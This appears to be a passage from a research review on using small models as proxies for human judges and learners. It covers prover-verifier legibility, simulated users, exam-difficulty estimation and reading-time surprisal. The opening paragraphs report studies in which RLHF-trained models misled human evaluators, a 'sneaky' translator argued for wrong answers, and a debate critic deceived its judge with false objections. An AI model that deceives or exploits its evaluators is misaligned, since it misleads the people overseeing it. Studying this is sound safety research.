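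A prover trained on human approval could learn to exploit its judges, as one trained on a model's approval could. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers from before and after standard training on human preferences. The training didn't make the model better at the tasks, but people's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about long texts and 18.3% for programming.

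Adding a critic, a second model that comments on the answer, is another way to make deception harder. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of strong and weak models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A critic clearly helped the weak judge in three of them, where the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that using critics during training also makes models less likely to exploit the judge, but in a similar experiment it describes, the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections. Neither study tested whether critics made the answers easier for people to check.

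### Solving and explaining separately

Kirchner and colleagues thought their method might overstate how much accuracy is lost by making solutions legible, because the prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to turn its working into a clear explanation.

In February 2026, Kim and Lee trained a 7-billion-parameter solver for correct answers, then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's working for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer, whether or not it was right. In its sneaky role, it had to argue for a wrong answer. With this setup, completeness still requires the verifier to accept correct solutions, but no longer requires every solution to be correct.

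| Model | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary game, with one prover | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the explanations caused almost no loss of accuracy. The last row, a partial replication of Kirchner and colleagues' game, shows an even larger loss than they found. However, Kim and Lee used different models, prompts and training algorithms, and stopped after four rounds. Kim and Lee also suspect that the prover in the ordinary game did badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

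A translator's explanation may also differ from how the solver reached its answer, because only the answer has to be the same.

Kim and Lee left testing the explanations on people to future work, and nobody seems to have repeated Kirchner and colleagues' human experiment. One of Kim and Lee's examples suggests why testing on people matters. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's explanation lists 42 books for the first day and 126 for the second, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's version has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. A reader has to notice the missing step and do the addition to tell which answer is right.

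## How well small models stand in for people

Kirchner and colleagues' results don't show whether the small verifier and the people misjudged the same solutions. Research outside distillation has come closer to making that comparison. Some studies compare the scores of models and people on the same material, and others test whether the same questions are hard for both.

### Simulated users

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes SimEvals, a method for deciding which explanations of an AI's decisions to test on people. The researcher trains a small model on exactly the information a participant would see, together with the right answers. If the model learns little from one kind of explanation, the researcher can leave that kind out of the human study. Rong and colleagues also suggest simulating users to save money.

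Chen and colleagues tried the method on three tasks:

- **Predicting an output.** This is Hase and Bansal's forward test, and the human scores come from their study. The simulated user trains on another model's outputs, so it is a distilled student that also receives explanations.
- **Predicting the effect of a change.** Participants saw a piece of furniture's height, length and predicted price, and said whether a greater length would raise the price.
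- **Finding a fault.** Participants said whether a model that predicts incomes had learned from faulty data, in which the average age replaced some people's real ages.

Each of the last two tasks had 80 participants, recruited online, with 20 per experimental condition. Each person practised on 15 examples with feedback and then answered 15 more. SHAP, like LIME, scores how much each feature influenced a decision. Anchors lists conditions that are enough to determine the decision, and a GAM is a model simple enough to supply its own feature scores.

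| Task | Explanation | Model's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting an output | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Effect of a change | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| Finding a fault | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
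| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

In the first two tasks, these figures are for a model trained on 16 examples, about as many as people had. The explanations that helped the model most also helped people most, which is good evidence that a simulated user can pick out a very useful explanation. But the model's accuracy doesn't predict people's accuracy. With LIME, the model got nearly all the furniture questions right, while only some people worked out how to use the scores.

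Smaller differences were unreliable. On the furniture task, the model with 16 examples ranked the three weaker conditions in the same order as people did. With 1,000 examples it ranked them in the opposite order (SHAP 64.9%, GAM 63.5%, none 60.3%). Chen and colleagues warn that differences this small may not carry over to people.

The type of student also mattered. Chen and colleagues repeated the furniture task with LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, in place of the neural network. With LIME's scores, LightGBM did no better than guessing after 16 examples but reached 99.6% after 64. A researcher who gave LightGBM as few examples as people had would have got a false negative and rejected the only explanation that helped people.

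In the first task, LIME had an advantage partly because the researchers included its own estimate of the answer in the explanation. When the model received only the feature scores, its accuracy with 16 examples fell to 86.3%, below its accuracy with Anchors.

People also had difficulties that the simulation couldn't reveal. In pilot studies they struggled with three or more features, so the final furniture task used two. Many also misread the instructions, which the simulated user never reads. They thought a positive score for length meant that a longer item would cost more, so the researchers shortened the instructions. The human scores in the table were therefore collected after the researchers had removed some of these problems.

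### When both find no benefit

The next test of SimEvals, in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023), compared simulated users with professional analysts who review online purchases for fraud. In an earlier study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, the analysts had judged 500 transactions with each of three kinds of explanation, and other transactions with only the fraud model's score. The table shows the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, so lower is better.

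| Explanation | Fraud model alone | Simulated analyst | Real analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |
| Score only | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |

Neither the simulated nor the real analysts clearly did better with any explanation than with the score alone. Martin and colleagues take this agreement as initial evidence for the method, but it is weak. At the 5% significance level, a simulation that produced only noise would also show no significant benefit about 95% of the time, so it would nearly always match a human study that found no benefit. Martin and colleagues also acknowledge that their samples were too small to detect modest differences.

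LIME had the worst result in both studies, but this isn't much evidence either, because the transactions in its row may have been harder. Each row uses different transactions, and the fraud model alone also did worst on LIME's.

Martin and colleagues also checked whether the simulation predicted which individual transactions the analysts would call fraudulent. It gave a higher score to a transaction the analysts flagged than to one they passed 68% to 73% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the fraud model's own score. The simulation therefore predicted the analysts' decisions no better than the fraud model did. A convincing test would need some explanations that help people and some that don't.

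### Do models and people find the same questions hard?

Exams provide much more data, because testing organisations record how many people get each question right. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 language models four exams with between 667 and 1,385 questions each. They used the models' mistakes to estimate how hard each question was for the models, then compared this with how hard it was for people. The rank correlation between the two was 0.13 for a medical licensing exam, about 0.3 for two tests of reading and language, and 0.39 for maths.

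As proxies for people, the models gave many false positives (questions that models could answer but people found hard) and few false negatives. Of the third of medical questions that people found hardest, more than 90% of the models solved 70%. Most of the models failed at most 1.3% of the questions that people found easiest. So a question that most models fail is probably hard for people too, but a question that models can answer may still be very hard for people.

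A weaker model might match people better, and the simplest way to get one is to tell a strong model to act weak. Li and colleagues tried this, but the models' accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point.

Balog and Bakken (2026) had the same problem in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, which used reading tests taken by 2,359 Norwegian pupils. They told six language models to answer like a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might make mistakes, but the models still got 96% to 99% right, compared with 69% for the pupils.

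Balog and Bakken then limited the models' memory. In one version, the model could write down at most two facts relevant to the question. In another, it could write down at most four facts from the whole text without seeing the question. In both versions, the model then answered from its notes, without the text. The table shows how well each method predicted which questions the pupils found hard.

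| Who answered | Correlation with pupils' difficulty |
|---|---|
| Models told to act like a child | 0.24 to 0.33 |
| Models with four facts from the text | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Models with two facts for the question | 0.29 to 0.46 |
| Random guessing | 0.41 |
| A different group of real pupils | 0.90 |

Random guessing matched the pupils' results better than any model that was only told to act like a child, presumably because some types of question are harder for everyone. A guesser gets half the true-or-false questions right but very few of those that require ticking every correct box, which the pupils also found hardest. The best memory-limited model's correlation of 0.46 is much less impressive than it looks, because guessing did almost as well.

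Results for maths are better. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) prompted ten models to play whole classes of pupils, at four levels of ability, answering 631 multiple-choice questions from a US national assessment. They then compared the share of simulated pupils who answered each question correctly with the real share. The two shares correlated at about 0.40 to 0.78 for single models. Averaging all ten models gave correlations of 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the school grade, and averaging the three best gave 0.75 to 0.82.

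Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models that are worse at maths often make better simulated pupils. Gemma-2-9B solved 72% of the problems when it answered normally, and its correlations ran from 0.61 to 0.74. Llama-3.3-70B solved 92% but simulated pupils relatively poorly. However, Gemma-3-27B solved slightly more problems than Llama-3-8B (83% against 81%), and its correlations were above 0.70, against 0.42 to 0.44 for Llama-3-8B. The model family therefore seems to matter at least as much as maths ability.

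Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. In one test, Acquaye and colleagues gave every simulated pupil in a class the same first name. For the oldest grade, the correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.77 depending on the name. Anyone who tries many prompts and keeps the best one will therefore overestimate how well the method works on new questions.

Simulated pupils also made different mistakes from real pupils. The two groups' most popular wrong answers matched on only 31% to 47% of questions. Guessing among three or four wrong options would match 25% to 33% of the time. So a model can predict that a question is hard without showing what people misunderstand about it.

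Small models can also be trained on real pupils' answers. Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) did this in *SMART* with Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. They first trained each model to write answers like those of pupils at a given ability level, then to prefer answers whose scores were more likely at that level. On questions the models hadn't seen, predicted difficulty correlated with real difficulty at 0.65 to 0.67 for reading and 0.31 to 0.39 for programming.

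But a much simpler method, which used the difficulty of the most similar question in the training data, did nearly as well on reading, with a correlation of 0.60. With only 49 reading questions, a 95% confidence interval around 0.67 runs from roughly 0.48 to 0.80, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Scarlatos and colleagues also say they need larger test sets. The reading models learned from about 85,000 human answers, so this method saves money only after someone has collected a lot of human data.

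All these studies compare how hard questions are to answer, rather than how hard it is to learn the answers. A pupil may get a question wrong because of one unfamiliar word, then get it right after a one-sentence explanation. So a model could rank questions by difficulty exactly as people do and still be a poor guide to which ones a lesson would help people answer.

### Smaller models and reading times

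Reading speed gives another reason to think a weaker model can match people better. People generally spend longer on words they don't expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability a language model gives the word. A word with a probability of one in four has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of one in 1,000 has about 10.

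Oh and Schuler (2023) found that surprisal from larger language models predicted reading times worse than surprisal from smaller ones. According to *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025), the main reason is that larger models are better at predicting rare words. Suppose a small model gives an unusual name a probability of one in 100,000, and a large model gives it one in 100. The surprisal falls from 16.6 bits to 6.6, but a reader who didn't expect the name still slows down. The 2025 paper also finds the effect in brain scans.

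The amount of training matters as well as size. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) describes a finding by Oh and Schuler that the match with reading times improved until models had trained on about two billion words, then got worse. The paper itself finds that the models that behave most like simple counts of short word sequences predict reading times best. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules out the possibility that large models do worse because they had already seen the test passages.

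But the effect isn't universal. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Chinese models on the same text and tested them on three sets of eye-tracking data. The table shows how much each model's surprisal improved predictions of the total time people spent on each word. Higher is better, but the numbers are comparable only within a column.

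| Parameters | Detective novel | News reports | Encyclopedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,216 | 365 | 100 |
| 70 million | 2,219 | 488 | 103 |
| 160 million | 2,506 | 508 | 100 |
| 410 million | 2,610 | 396 | 68 |
| 1.4 billion | 2,642 | 396 | 28 |

The largest model was best for the novel, a middle-sized one was best for the news, and the three smallest were about equally good for the encyclopedia passages. Similarity to simple word counts could explain the decline for the news and encyclopedia passages, but not the results for the novel.

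Researchers who use a small student as a proxy for people therefore can't assume that a smaller one is more like a person. They would have to compare students of different sizes with human data to find the right size, which may change with the material. Distillation may also make a student somewhat less like people. Zhu and colleagues trained their small models on ordinary text, but a distilled student learns to copy a large model's probabilities, so it may also copy the large model's unusually good predictions of rare words.

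### What a proper test would take

None of this research tests whether a student's success at learning something predicts people's success at learning the same thing. To do that, a researcher needs many items, because a correlation based on a few can easily be due to chance. With $n$ items, the smallest correlation that reaches the 5% significance level is

$$r = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+n-2}}$$

where $t$ is the usual threshold from Student's t-distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. For four items $t$ is 4.30, so $r$ has to reach $4.30/\sqrt{18.5+2}$, or 0.95.

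| Number of items | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.20 |

Across the four conditions of Chen and colleagues' furniture task, the correlation between the model's accuracy and people's is 0.98 when the model has 16 training examples and 0.94 when it has 1,000. Whether the same human data pass the test therefore depends on how many examples the researcher gives the model. In the fraud study, the correlation across the four conditions is only 0.41.

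Passing the test also isn't enough to make a student useful. If 30 items give a correlation of 0.36, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.64, and the student's results would account for only about 13% of the variation in people's results.

Errors in measuring either side make the correlation look weaker than it is. If $R_p$ and $R_s$ are the reliabilities of the human and student scores (the share of the variation in each that isn't noise), then

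$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_p R_s}$$

Suppose the true correlation between human and student scores is 0.6, but each item has so few human participants that the human scores have a reliability of only 0.5, compared with 0.9 for the student's. The observed correlation will be about 0.40. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting it needs about 47 items, compared with about 20 if both measurements were perfectly reliable. The AlphaZero study's human scores, which came from one grandmaster per concept, would be much too noisy.

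A good experiment would use perhaps 100 items, including many that student models fail. People would take a test on each item, study a lesson and then solve new problems without help, while a control group studied unrelated examples. The researcher would fix all the settings in advance and train student models from several model families on the same lessons. The student models' scores would have to predict people's improvement better than simple measures such as lesson length or question format.

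Testing people would cost less than it sounds if ordinary people could learn the material. Chen and colleagues paid each online participant $2.50 for a session that took 21 minutes on average. At that rate, 20 people for each of 100 items would cost $5,000, or $10,000 with a control group of the same size. Platform fees would be extra.

Students are even cheaper. Chen and colleagues' simulated users generally didn't need a graphics processor (GPU), and Acquaye and colleagues' simulated classes took between 4 and 48 GPU-hours, or $8 to $96 at an assumed price of $2 per hour. Acquaye and colleagues say that a human pilot study of exam questions can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Training three students on each of 100 items would cost $600 if each run took one GPU-hour.

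A student model would save much more money on material that only grandmasters or research mathematicians can learn, but validating it on that material would also cost much more. Validating it on material that is cheaper to test may not be enough, because a student that works for one subject may not work for another. Scarlatos and colleagues' method did much worse on programming than on reading, although they trained models on human answers in both subjects.
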